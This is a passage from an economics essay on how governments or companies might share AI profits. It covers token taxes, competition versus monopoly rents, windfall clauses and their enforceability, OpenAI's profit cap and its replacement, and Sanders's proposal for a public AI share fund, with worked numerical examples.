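The main objection to a token tax is that it applies whether or not the seller earns a rent. In the earlier example, the open-weight model costs $1 a job to run and sells for $1, while the frontier model costs $2 and can sell for $6. The table shows the effect of adding a 10 per cent token tax to both.

| | Open-weight model | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Price before the tax | $1.00 | $6.00 |
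| Price with the tax | $1.10 | $6.10 |
| Tax | $0.10 | $0.55 |
| What the seller keeps | $1.00 | $5.55 |
| Seller's loss | $0 | $0.45 |

Sellers of the open-weight model have no rent, so their customers pay the whole tax. The frontier developer can raise its price by only 10 cents before customers prefer the open-weight model, so it has to absorb the other 45 cents. A token tax therefore takes some rent where there is any. But if the developer needed its whole $4 margin to pay for training, the 45 cents comes out of a normal return, and the tax makes the next model harder to fund.

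OpenAI is an extreme case because its loss in the third quarter of 2026 exceeded its revenue. A 10 per cent tax on its $10 billion of sales would have cost it up to about $1 billion if it couldn't raise prices, while an excess profits tax would have cost it nothing.

Irwin and colleagues reply that governments could wait until AI is transforming the economy and then tax only companies whose profits pass a threshold. This would spare companies that lose money. But it would also make the token tax more like an excess profits tax, and the government would have to measure profits, which a tax on sales was supposed to avoid.

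The exemption for businesses limits how much the tax can raise. OpenAI and Anthropic had combined sales of $27 billion in the third quarter, or $108 billion a year at that rate. A 10 per cent tax on all of these sales would raise about $11 billion a year if sales didn't fall. If consumers accounted for a fifth of sales, the same tax on final use alone would raise about $2 billion. A tax on final use couldn't replace much of the revenue from taxes on wages unless consumers came to spend far more on AI.

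A government could tax the same spending more simply by including AI in its ordinary consumption tax. Value-added taxes already cover many digital services and let businesses reclaim what they pay. In *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, Muresianu argues for a general shift towards taxing consumption and against special taxes on AI. A separate token tax makes more sense for a government that wants to tax AI at a higher rate than other goods.

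### Tax the rents or compete them away?

Governments can reduce monopoly rents by encouraging competition, but that leaves less rent to tax. In *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, Nayebi (2026) tries to measure this trade-off by calculating how capable AI would have to be to fund $12,000 a year for every American adult, about 11 per cent of GDP. If the public collects 14.5 per cent of AI income after costs, roughly the effective federal rate on company profits, AI would have to be about 5.6 times as productive as today's automation at the tasks it can do. If the public collects a third, the threshold falls to 3.2 times. Further increases help less, since collecting all of it would lower the threshold only to about 1.6 times.

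Concentrated markets lower the threshold too, because monopoly profit adds to the income the state can tax. In Nayebi's formula, the threshold falls from 5.6 under full competition to about 4.6 if two equal companies share the market. Nayebi presents this as a result about funding and doesn't conclude that concentration is good for people.

The direction of these results is more believable than the numbers. Nayebi assumes that costs equal 60 per cent of AI income. If the public collects 14.5 per cent of the rest, it gets 5.8 per cent of the total. Raising 11 per cent of GDP would then require AI income of about 190 per cent of GDP, which is impossible because AI income is part of GDP. If the public collects a third, AI would still have to earn 83 per cent of GDP. Nayebi also counts all the income from AI capital as rent, including the normal return, and assumes that people invest the same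 share of output however much of that income the state takes. In practice, taking a third of it would discourage some investment and push the threshold back up.

The calculation also leaves out what users lose when prices rise. Suppose an AI job costs $2 to run. At a price of $2, customers buy 8 million jobs a year, and they buy one million fewer for each dollar added to the price. A monopolist would charge $6. The table compares taking a third of the monopolist's profit with raising the same amount through a tax on each job in a competitive market. Users' gain is the value they get from the jobs, minus what they pay.

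| | Price | Jobs | Users' gain | Profit after tax | Tax revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition, no tax | $2.00 | 8 million | $32 million | $0 | $0 |
| Monopoly, a third of profit taxed | $6.00 | 4 million | $8 million | $10.7 million | $5.3 million |
| Competition, tax of 73 cents a job | $2.73 | 7.3 million | $26.4 million | $0 | $5.3 million |

Raising $5.3 million for the state costs users $24 million under the monopoly and $5.6 million under competition. Even if the state gave users all of the monopolist's $16 million profit, they would still be $8 million worse off than under competition without a tax. Making a basic income easier to fund is therefore a poor reason to protect a monopoly.

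*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about workers. In its model, a monopolist raises the price of AI and slows its adoption. This protects the wages of workers whom AI can replace but shrinks the economy. If the government compensates those workers through taxes and transfers, every group of workers can be better off under competition. Taxing part of the monopolist's profit doesn't restore the lost output, just as taxing the ferry's profit doesn't lower its fare. Taxing the whole profit does restore it in the model, but only because Jackson and Kanik assume that a monopolist left with no profit chooses to produce the competitive amount.

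They also find that monopoly profits would come too late to compensate the first workers who lose out, because wages fall faster than the monopolist's profit grows when companies begin to adopt AI. In one simulation, the profit could cover the workers' losses only once AI was about 5.9 times as productive as when companies first adopted it. Until then, the government would also have to tax people whose pay had risen because of AI, such as the engineers who build it.

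The case for competition is weaker when profits pay for training. If a model in the earlier example cost $12 million a year to train, a developer charging the competitive price of $2 a job would recover none of that, so nobody would train it. The monopolist could pay for training out of its $16 million profit and still have $4 million left. A government could tax that $4 million heavily, but if it forced the price down to $2, users would have no model. Jackson and Kanik leave open whether a monopoly might speed up AI development enough to make up for its high prices.

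Competition also can't remove a rent that comes from real scarcity. If one company owned all 500 sites with a large grid connection and was using every one, dividing them among 50 companies wouldn't create another site, and the rent would be just as high. Approving more connections would take several years to lower the rent. Until then, a government can tax the rent on the existing sites without raising the price of AI.

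## What is a windfall clause, and would it bind?

A windfall clause is a company's promise to give away part of its profits if they become enormous. It doesn't need a new law, and it could benefit people in countries where no AI company pays tax. According to EA Forum's *Windfall Clause*, the idea first appeared in *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom proposed a "common good principle", under which people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. A windfall clause would let a company commit to that principle in advance.

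In their detailed proposal, *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) suggest treating annual profit as a windfall once it reaches about 1 per cent of gross world product, the combined output of every country. A fixed sum would be a poor threshold, because a trillion dollars would be a much smaller share of an economy that AI had made ten times larger.

### The brackets in today's money

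Their illustrative clause works like an income tax, with a higher rate on each successive slice of profit. The table converts it into dollars, using a rounded figure of $120 trillion a year for world output.

| Profit as a share of world output | Profit in today's money | Share of this slice the company gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
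| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Over 10% | Over $12 trillion | 50% |

A company with a profit of $2.4 trillion would owe $10.8 billion on the second slice and $240 billion on the third. The total of $251 billion is about 10 per cent of its profit.

When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, Saudi Aramco was the only company whose profits reached even the second bracket. Nvidia's profits now reach it too. The clause counts profit before tax, so operating profit is a closer measure than net income. Nvidia's latest quarterly operating profit, multiplied by four, is $310 billion, or about 0.26 per cent of world output, and on that it would owe $1.9 billion. Its net income, annualised the same way, is $261 billion. The $49 billion difference is roughly its ordinary tax, which is about 25 times what it would owe under the clause.

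SK Hynix would owe about $1.3 billion on the same basis, and TSMC is just below the first threshold. Nvidia's profit would have to quadruple to reach the 20 per cent bracket, which would take two years if it doubled annually. OpenAI and Anthropic, which are losing money, would owe nothing. Chipmakers may therefore earn a windfall before any AI developer does, and a clause signed only by developers would not cover it.

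The brackets also don't distinguish rent from a normal return. If a company had invested $10 trillion and its investors needed a 12 per cent return, a profit of $1.2 trillion would include no rent, but the company would still owe almost $11 billion.

### Why sign early?

A promise to give away money that a company will probably never earn costs very little. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company in 2019 with a 1 per cent chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards. With world output forecast at $268 trillion in 2060, the company would owe $488 billion a year. They discount the payments at 10 per cent a year, multiply by the 1 per cent chance, and value the promise at $649 million. They discount by cutting each payment by a tenth for every year until it is due. The more usual method, dividing by 1.1 for each year, gives about $1.1 billion, which a large technology company could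 still afford.

The cost of signing rises quickly as a windfall becomes more likely. A company with an even chance of reaching the same profit in five years would be making a promise worth about $1.7 trillion today. It would have much more reason to refuse, which is why O'Keefe and colleagues call the project urgent.

They think signing early would also help companies recruit staff, win over customers and avoid harsher taxes or nationalisation. These benefits would begin immediately, while companies would pay later, if at all.

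The promise may no longer be cheap. Anthropic is worth about $1.5 trillion. If that value reflects a fairly certain payout of $120 billion a year, the clause would cost shareholders almost nothing. But suppose it reflects a 5 per cent chance of earning and paying out $2.4 trillion a year, and otherwise nothing. At 12.5 times the yearly payout, as in the earlier valuation example, success would make the company worth $30 trillion. The clause would take about a tenth of that, so signing today would cost shareholders an expected $157 billion.

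The expected cost also matters legally. Under the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, directors may give company money to charity if the gift is reasonable. For guidance, courts look to the limit on tax-deductible company donations, which is 10 per cent of taxable income. A windfall payment could exceed that, but O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the company signs. They compare it to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors valued the company at $100 million. The options eventually brought him $5.3 billion, which would have been far too much pay in 2005 if anyone had foreseen it.

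This argument is good for a company with a remote chance of a windfall, but weaker for one whose share price depends on a windfall. OpenAI and Anthropic have some extra freedom because both are public benefit corporations, whose directors may weigh a public purpose against profit.

### Would a clause make the AI race safer?

O'Keefe and colleagues mainly wanted to share the money. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, asked whether a clause could also persuade competing developers to be more careful. In their model, each company chooses how much safety work to do. Safety work slows a company down, and the fastest company wins the whole market. If the winner's safety level is 40 per cent, there is a 60 per cent chance of a disaster that leaves every company with nothing.

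Suppose two companies each consider a win by the other half as bad as a disaster. The leader is far enough ahead to do 20 percentage points more safety work than its rival and still tie. In the model, it chooses a safety level of 40 per cent. To beat it, the rival would have to cut its own safety to 20 per cent, which would give it a 20 per cent chance of the whole prize. Accepting defeat is equally good for the rival, because it gives a 40 per cent chance of an outcome worth half as much. If the leader were any more careful, the rival would do better by overtaking it.

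Now suppose both companies have promised to give away part of the prize, and each values a donated dollar at 60 cents. The rival has less reason to overtake, because much of the money will go to the same causes whoever wins. The smallest promise that makes the leader choose full safety is:

Share given away = (1 − s) / (1 − d × s)

Here, s is the safety level without a clause, 0.4, and d is the value a company loses when it donates a dollar instead of keeping it, also 0.4. The answer is about 71 per cent. In the table, a safe win with no donation is worth 100 and a disaster is worth 0.

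| | No clause | 71 per cent given away |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of avoiding disaster | 40% | 100% |
| Expected value to the leader | 40 | 71 |
| Expected value to the rival | 20 | 57 |

Both companies gain, although the winner gives away most of its prize. Bova and colleagues find that companies have more reason to join when the race is more dangerous, for example because more of them are competing. Knowing who is ahead often gives them still more reason. But a leader that can already win while staying fully safe loses by joining.

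The result depends on every competitor signing, because the clause in the model takes effect only when they all have. That would include open-weight developers in China. The model also assumes that there is a single winner, that the winner keeps its promise, and that nobody can earn a windfall without risking disaster, although Nvidia could earn one by selling chips.

The effect also depends on how much the winner promises to give away. If the winner gave away only 10 per cent, roughly what the illustrative brackets take from a profit of $2.4 trillion, the chance of avoiding disaster in this example would rise from 40 to 43 per cent. A clause intended to slow the race would have to take a far larger share than the one O'Keefe and colleagues sketched.

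### What if the company refuses to pay?

A company that owed money under a windfall clause would by then be one of the most powerful organisations in the world. The AI safety researcher Jan Leike raised this problem in a critique posted on the Effective Altruism Forum as *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*. He argued that if a company made $11 trillion in a year, it would be rational to spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape the clause. Even if the drafters had spent $10 million on closing its loopholes, the company could spend a million times as much on fighting it.

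The illustrative brackets would take about $2 trillion from that profit, so the company would have less to gain than Leike assumed, though still a lot. One commenter replied that legal spending has diminishing returns, since the best lawyers can't change the evidence or choose the judge. That seems right for a dispute over clear wording, but it is less reassuring if the company can also pressure the government that makes the law.

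A company might refuse to pay even without a clever legal argument. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a law student's analysis of English law, points out that damages for breaking a contract only compensate the other side. If a company owes $251 billion and has a 95 per cent chance of losing in court, refusing to pay has an expected cost of about $238 billion plus legal fees. Refusing is therefore cheaper unless the fees and the harm to the company's reputation together exceed about $13 billion.

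The recipients would be in a worse position if the company broke its promise before the windfall arrived, for example by selling its technology, because they would have to prove what they had lost. An English court ignores losses it considers "remote speculation", and a judge might well take that view of a claim that one company is about to earn 1 per cent of world output.

The court could instead order the company to keep its promise, but it usually won't if the promise was a pure gift or if money would be adequate compensation. The analysis therefore recommends that recipients give something in return, and that companies promise shares instead of cash, because courts are more willing to order a company to hand over shares that nobody can buy elsewhere. A panel of experts named in the contract could also estimate the loss, although the company would want sceptics on it.

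Recipients may find the promise easier to enforce under American law. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a widely used statement of contract law under which a promise to a charity can bind even if the charity gave nothing in return. California and New York are stricter and require that somebody acted on the promise.

### Keeping profits below the threshold

Some ways of avoiding the clause are easy to block. If a company moves profits to a subsidiary, the contract can cover the whole group's profits. The company also can't empty its accounts by paying dividends first, because it has to allow for its debts before paying shareholders.

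Selling the technology is harder to deal with. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a sale wouldn't help a company avoid the clause, because the price would count as profit and the clause would apply to it. That works if the buyer pays after the windfall has arrived. But if the company with a 5 per cent chance of earning $2.4 trillion a year sold its technology for $1.5 trillion, it would owe about $71 billion, less than half the $157 billion it could expect to donate if it kept the technology. If it booked half the price in each of two years, it would owe only $13 billion. The buyer, which never signed the clause, could then keep the whole windfall.

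The contract could forbid any sale to a buyer that won't accept the clause. But an English court won't make a company break its contract with a buyer who acted in good faith. Publicising the clause might help, because a buyer who knew about it could not easily claim good faith. Publicity wouldn't stop employees from leaving to start a new company, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI.

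A company can also reduce what it owes by spending its income before it becomes profit. Suppose a developer would have made $2.4 trillion in profit but spends $1.5 trillion of that on pay and on training its next models. Its profit falls to $900 billion, and it owes $7.8 billion instead of $251 billion. A court could not simply treat the spending as evasion, because developers have to keep investing to stay ahead and the company may have had good reasons. Some of the windfall would go to highly paid researchers instead of the public.

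O'Keefe and colleagues suggest basing the payments on the company's market value, which managers can't reduce without angering shareholders. Altman's tax on companies has the same advantage, but under either scheme a company might owe money in a year when it made no profit.

### Who would receive the money?

An equal split of $251 billion among eight billion people comes to about $31 each. That would matter to the poorest, but it wouldn't replace anyone's wages in a rich country. The money could do more good if it went to the people who need it most, but somebody would have to decide who they are.

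In *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, a 2023 post on the same forum, Larks objects that the company's chief executive would probably choose where the money goes. Suppose a founder owns 10 per cent of a company that makes a profit of 100. Without a clause, the founder's share is 10. If a clause takes half of the profit and the founder decides where it goes, the founder has 5 to keep and 50 to give away. For someone with strong political views, that may be a bigger prize than the original 10. A rival with opposite views would then have even more reason to race, so the clause would have the opposite effect to the one Bova and colleagues found.

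This is a serious objection to a badly designed clause, but it can be remedied. As Larks also suggests, the company can name the recipients when it signs, before it knows whether it will win. If all developers name the same recipients, no developer gains influence by coming first. O'Keefe and colleagues propose independent bodies with legal duties to the public, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, has been researching a "Windfall Trust" that would belong to everyone on earth. Larks replies that management would still have a great deal of influence over how such a trust was set up.

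Larks also pointed out that because the clause applies to profit before tax, a company could owe more than it earns on each extra unit of profit. A company in the top bracket would owe 50 out of each extra 100 under the clause. If it also faced Norway's 78 per cent oil tax and couldn't deduct the donation, it would owe 128 in total. Applying the clause to profit after tax would fix this. O'Keefe and colleagues would let a well-designed global tax replace the clause.

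### How OpenAI replaced its profit cap

OpenAI's profit cap is the closest thing to a real test of a windfall clause. In 2019 OpenAI limited what its first outside investors could earn to 100 times their investment. Someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything above the cap would go to the non-profit that controlled the company. OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later investors.

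OpenAI reportedly loosened the cap before anyone reached it. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* cites 2023 news reports that the cap would rise by 20 per cent a year from 2025, a change OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that rate, a cap of 100 times would become 619 times after ten years and over 3,800 times after twenty.

In October 2025, OpenAI replaced the capped structure with ordinary shares. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake worth about $130 billion and the right to more shares if the company reached a certain valuation (Taylor, 2025, *Built to benefit everyone*). Microsoft's 27 per cent stake was worth about $135 billion (Fortune, 2025), which implies that the whole company was worth about $500 billion.

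To see what the Foundation gained and lost, suppose the caps would have let investors and staff take a total of $1 trillion before the non-profit received anything. After the change, the Foundation held a stake of about 26 per cent, not counting its right to more shares.

| Total paid out over OpenAI's lifetime | Non-profit's share under the caps | Foundation's share with 26 per cent |
|---|---|---|
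| $0.5 trillion | $0 | $0.13 trillion |
| $1 trillion | $0 | $0.26 trillion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $0.52 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

In this example, the Foundation does better with shares if OpenAI pays out less than about $1.35 trillion, and much worse if it pays out far more. The change to shares may have been sensible for a charity that wanted money soon, and it made raising capital easier for OpenAI. But it gave up most of the share of very large profits that a windfall clause is meant to secure.

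The timing fits the prediction that a company will want to weaken such a promise once it might have to keep it. According to a comment on *Four predictions about OpenAI's plans to retain nonprofit*, OpenAI's first investors would have reached their cap at a valuation of $300 billion if the company was worth $3 billion or less in 2019 (ignoring the effect of new shares). OpenAI passed that level in 2025. The organisation entitled to the excess profits also controlled the company, so it could agree to new terms without OpenAI having to break a contract with an outsider. A more durable clause would need an independent recipient that could refuse such changes.

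The Foundation's stake was worth about $167 billion on paper at the end of 2025, with $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). At OpenAI's more recent valuation of $1.25 trillion, a 26 per cent stake would be worth $325 billion, though the Foundation's percentage falls when OpenAI sells shares to new investors. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that the Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, or roughly $1 for every $4,000 it owned at the end of the year. It had most of that wealth for only two months of the year, so the 2025 figure is a poor guide to its future giving.

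Other voluntary commitments don't depend on a windfall. In a single quarter, Anthropic recorded a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations, more than Nvidia would owe in a year under the illustrative brackets. OpenAI may also reportedly give the US government a 5 per cent stake (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*). Some founders make personal pledges. Billionaires who join the Giving Pledge promise to donate more than half of their wealth, but the pledge isn't legally binding, whereas the Founders Pledge commits entrepreneurs to give away part of the proceeds when they sell their shares.

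### A windfall clause compared with an oil contract

A windfall clause resembles a production-sharing contract signed before drilling. Early agreement helps in both cases, because neither side yet knows how much it is giving up.

But the oil company gets the right to drill in return for its promise, and the government can usually require any company that buys the field to accept the existing terms. A developer that signs a windfall clause receives only goodwill, and the intended recipients have nothing comparable to withhold from it.

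The balance of power also shifts toward the company after signing, whereas in oil it shifts toward the state. An AI developer that has earned a windfall has more money and influence than when it signed, while the charities on the other side of the contract are no stronger. The main risk is therefore that the company will pay less than it agreed to, while in oil the hold-up problem means the main risk is that the state will demand more.

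A government could make a windfall clause more like an oil contract by offering something in return. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that some American cities help to pay for a sports team's stadium, and in exchange the owner agrees to share the proceeds if the team later sells for a very high price. A government could make a similar deal when it gives a developer public land, a grid connection or access to medical records. The developer's promise would be easier to enforce in court because it would no longer be a gift, and the government could write the clause into the lease or licence so that any later owner had to accept it.

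## Would public shares in AI companies work like an oil fund?

A windfall clause is a promise from a company that may later be powerful enough to break it. Shares give the public a stronger claim, because a company can't pay its founders a dividend without paying the same dividend on every other share of that class. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, OpenAI and President Trump each proposed giving the American public shares in AI companies. Sanders and OpenAI both cited Alaska's oil fund as a model, and Sanders also cited Norway's.

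### Norway and Alaska

Norway's government puts its petroleum income into a fund that buys bonds, property and small stakes in thousands of companies, all outside Norway. If the oil price falls, the country loses income but keeps most of its savings. Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, puts the fund's value at more than $2 trillion, which is about $360,000 for each of Norway's 5.6 million people.

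Norway's government aims to spend only what it expects the fund to earn after inflation, which it estimates at 3 per cent a year. On $2 trillion that is $60 billion, or about $10,700 a person. The money goes into the ordinary budget, not to Norwegians as cheques. If the estimate is right, the fund will keep its value and can go on paying after the oil runs out.

Alaska's Permanent Fund has paid nearly every resident, including children, a yearly dividend since 1982. The state has put oil royalties into the fund for about 50 years, and it held more than $80 billion in 2025. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in June, lists recent dividends of $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025.

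The size of Alaska's dividend depends on politics as well as investment returns. The state has no income tax, and since 2018 it has also used the fund to pay for public services. It withdraws about 5 per cent of the fund's average value each year, which is $4 billion if that average is $80 billion. A dividend of $1,000 for some 630,000 people costs $0.63 billion, so more than four-fifths of the withdrawal goes elsewhere. The state's supreme court ruled in 2017 that legislators may set the dividend each year like any other spending, and it now competes with schools and roads for money.

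Alaska's dividend doesn't seem to stop people working. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu, in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022), compared Alaska with a "synthetic" Alaska, a weighted mix of other states whose employment had followed Alaska's before the payments began in 1982. After that, the share of people with jobs stayed about the same in both, while part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points in the real Alaska. They think some people did cut their hours, but residents' extra spending created enough local jobs to make up for it. This is good evidence about a payment of one or two thousand dollars a year, but much weaker evidence about one large enough to live on.

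### What Sanders's bill would do

The bill covers any company with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI data centres, AI chips and related equipment, large AI models or advanced robots. It would reach Nvidia and the cloud companies, which now make most of the profit, as well as the developers. Each company would issue free new shares to the government until the government held half. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100. If some shares carried extra votes, the government would get half of those too, so a founder couldn't keep control through a special class of stock.

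The American Action Forum, a think tank critical of the plan, points out that the bill would override company rules that require directors or shareholders to approve new shares. Companies also couldn't reduce what they owed by buying back shares first. If a company handed over too few shares, the amount it owed would rise to 60 per cent.

Seven commissioners would vote the government's shares and choose as many directors as those shares allowed. The president would appoint the commissioners from lists provided by the leaders of the Senate and the House, with at most four from one party, and could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Their goals would be worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The directors they chose could pursue these goals even at the other shareholders' expense, and nobody could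 sue them for it. Norway's fund managers have a much simpler job, which is to seek the best return they can get at an acceptable risk, and they rarely own enough of a company to run it.

With half of the votes, the commission could block any decision, but it couldn't force one through if all the private shareholders voted against it. Private shareholders rarely all vote, however. If they cast only 80 per cent of their votes, the commission would have 50 of every 90 votes cast, or 56 per cent.

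Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to split off their AI. The new AI company couldn't lend to, own or share directors with a business outside AI, and no such business could hold a stake in it. On a literal reading, Amazon would have to give up its stake in Anthropic and Microsoft its stake in OpenAI. Google would have to separate its search engine from the model that writes many of its answers. That would at least produce some of the outside prices now missing from Google's accounts, but 90 days is a very short time for such a split.

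Sanders introduced the bill without cosponsors (Munis 2026, *‘Make AI work for ordinary people’*), and Roll Call judged it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress (*Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*). If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, he will have to reintroduce it.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and the White House

OpenAI has proposed a "public wealth fund" to give every citizen a stake in growth from AI. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* cites a Financial Times report that Sam Altman wants every leading American developer to contribute 5 per cent of its shares. Altman told Sanders in a meeting that the public should own shares in AI companies, but that he couldn't support a 50 per cent stake.

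The Decoder reports that by July the talks with the government had gone on for more than a year but were still "conceptual", and that a deal might need an act of Congress. According to Munis, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, favoured a sovereign wealth fund for any shares, while the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted to put them into "Trump Accounts", a government savings scheme.

Anthropic's position is less clear. Sanders quotes the company as suggesting "national sovereign wealth funds with stakes in A.I.", but Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) described it in June as not taking part in the talks. In an essay that month, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that taxes on AI companies or on capital gains could pay for a basic income if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour. He mentioned capital accounts for everyone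 as another possibility.

Meanwhile the government has been acquiring shares in other companies, and by 1 December 2026 it had stakes in 41, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Trump has talked about adding Nvidia, and White House officials said people should take this seriously. But EconoTimes' *Trump Weighs U.S. Government Stake in Nvidia After Intel Deal* (2026) reports that he had not yet raised it with the company and that nobody had named a size or price for the stake.

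The table compares the oil funds with the two AI plans with numbers. The last row assumes that only OpenAI and Anthropic give 5 per cent of their shares, at their latest valuations of $1.25 trillion and $1.5 trillion, and that the fund pays out 5 per cent a year.

| Fund | Value | Value per resident | Yearly payout per resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Over $2 trillion | About $360,000 | $10,700, through the budget |
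| Alaska | Over $80 billion | About $110,000 | $5,400, of which $1,000 was the 2025 dividend |
| Sanders's bill | $7 trillion, by his estimate | $20,400 | $1,020 |
| 5 per cent of OpenAI and Anthropic | $138 billion | $400 | $20 |

Even a public stake in half of the AI industry would give each American far less than each Norwegian gets from oil, mainly because there are about 60 times as many Americans. At today's valuations, OpenAI's plan would give each American about enough to buy a modest lunch, although shares in AI companies might grow much faster than a diversified fund.

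### Where would the $1,000 come from?

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, estimates that paying out 5 per cent of the fund a year would give everyone more than $1,000. The arithmetic is correct if the fund is worth $7 trillion. Five per cent of that is $350 billion, or about $1,020 for each of about 343 million Americans.

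The difficulty is finding $350 billion in cash a year. Roll Call reports that the fund couldn't sell its shares and that Sanders expects the money to come from company dividends. Private shareholders would own the other half and receive the same dividend, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year. Nvidia's net income is running at about $261 billion a year. If it paid out all of that, the fund would get about $130 billion, or $380 a person.

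The problem is clearer at Anthropic, which made an operating loss in the first nine months of 2026. Half of the company would be worth $750 billion, and 5 per cent of that is $37.5 billion. For the public's half to yield that much, Anthropic would have to pay all its shareholders a total of $75 billion a year in dividends. Sanders accepts that many AI companies make no profit. Until they do, the payments would have to be much smaller than $1,000, or the government would have to borrow the difference.

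The $7 trillion figure also depends on the companies being worth as much after the levy as before. Issuing free shares doesn't by itself reduce a company's value. If a company worth $1,000 has 100 shares and gives the government 100 new ones, the price of each share falls from $10 to $5 and the government's half is worth $500. But the company's total value will fall if investors begin to fear a second levy or the company grows more slowly.

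The next table uses the earlier valuation formula, in which a company is worth next year's payout divided by the gap between the required return and the growth rate. The payout starts at 80.

| After the levy | Company's value | Fund's half | Yearly payment per American |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes: 12 per cent return, 4 per cent growth | 1,000 | 500 | $1,020 |
| Investors require 14 per cent | 800 | 400 | $816 |
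| Growth also slows to 3 per cent | 727 | 364 | $742 |
| Payouts also start a fifth lower | 582 | 291 | $594 |

A fund that never sells its shares can ignore the difference between the first and second rows, because the company pays the same dividends in both and only the share price changes. Slower growth and lower payouts are real losses, though a commission that puts worker welfare ahead of profit might choose to accept some of them.

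Some people would both pay the levy and share in its proceeds. Each American's portion of the fund would be worth $20,400. Someone with $40,800 of AI shares in a pension would lose $20,400 and so break even, while anyone with less would gain. Since most people own far less than that, and foreigners own some of the shares, a large majority of Americans would gain if the companies kept their value.

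### The trouble with a one-time levy

A capital levy is a one-time tax on existing wealth. Because the wealth already exists, the levy is in theory about as efficient as a land tax, as long as nobody expects it or thinks it will happen again.

Governments have seldom met those conditions. Barry Eichengreen (1989), in *The Capital Levy in Theory and Practice*, found that proposals for a levy usually led to long political arguments, which gave owners time to move their wealth abroad. The main success he identified was in Japan after the Second World War, when the occupying powers could impose the tax without democratic debate.

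Fear of a levy can also stop good projects. If a levy later took half of the AI project that cost 100 and was worth 104.5 on average, investors would be left with about 52. They would refuse to invest if they thought the chance of such a levy was more than about 9 per cent. A government that has just taken half of an industry's shares would have trouble persuading anyone that the chance was lower.

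Sanders's bill makes matters worse because its levy isn't really one-time. Any new company would owe half of its shares when its AI sales passed $200 million. In the race where ten firms each spend 20 for a prize of 300, the winner would keep only 150. A firm with one chance in ten would expect to receive 15 for its 20, so none of them would enter. The levy would also give a company just below the threshold a reason to avoid further sales. If the company were worth $2 billion, crossing the threshold would cost its owners $1 billion.

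Existing companies would also have to give the fund more shares whenever they raised money, one for every new share sold to an investor. Suppose a company worth 1,000, half of it already publicly owned, wants to build a data centre that costs 100 and will be worth 150.

| How the company pays for it | New money from private owners | Value of the private half afterwards | Private owners' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
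| Past profits or borrowing | 0 | 525 | +25 |
| New shares under Sanders's bill | 100 | 575 | −25 |
| New shares, if the fund paid for half | 50 | 575 | +25 |

The private half is worth 500 to begin with. If the company pays for the data centre out of past profits, the fund bears half the cost and gets half the benefit, and the project goes ahead. If the company sells new shares under the bill, private investors provide the whole 100 but get only half of what it buys, so they would pay for the data centre only if it were worth more than 200.

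This favours established companies, as a resource rent tax without refunds does. Nvidia can pay for its research out of profits, while OpenAI and Anthropic have depended on new investors. Shares given to staff as pay would also count. OpenAI gave out about $2.6 billion of these in the third quarter of 2026, and under the bill it would have owed the fund an equal amount.

The third row shows a remedy that Norway already uses for its stakes in oil fields. If the AI fund paid for half of each new share issue, the levy would still take half of the existing wealth but would not penalise new investment. However, the fund would need a great deal of cash at a time when its companies were paying few dividends.

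### Who would bear the losses?

Sanders's press release says that if AI companies lost value, "the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government". He told reporters this was because the government would not be paying for its shares.

He is right that the public would not lose money it had paid in, because it would have paid nothing. As a shareholder, it also would not owe a failed company's debts. But it could still lose the value of the shares it had been given. If AI shares fell by half, the fund would drop from $7 trillion to $3.5 trillion and the yearly payment from $1,020 to $510. The public and the private shareholders would each lose $3.5 trillion.

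The loss would be harder to absorb if the government relied on the money. The bill allows Congress to spend it on health care, education and housing as well as on direct payments. After a crash, the government would still have to pay hospitals while its revenue from taxes on company profits and capital gains was also falling.

The bill forbids using the fund's money to rescue a failing AI company. It doesn't stop Congress from using other money, and the government would have more reason to rescue a company if it owned half of it.

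### Public shares as insurance

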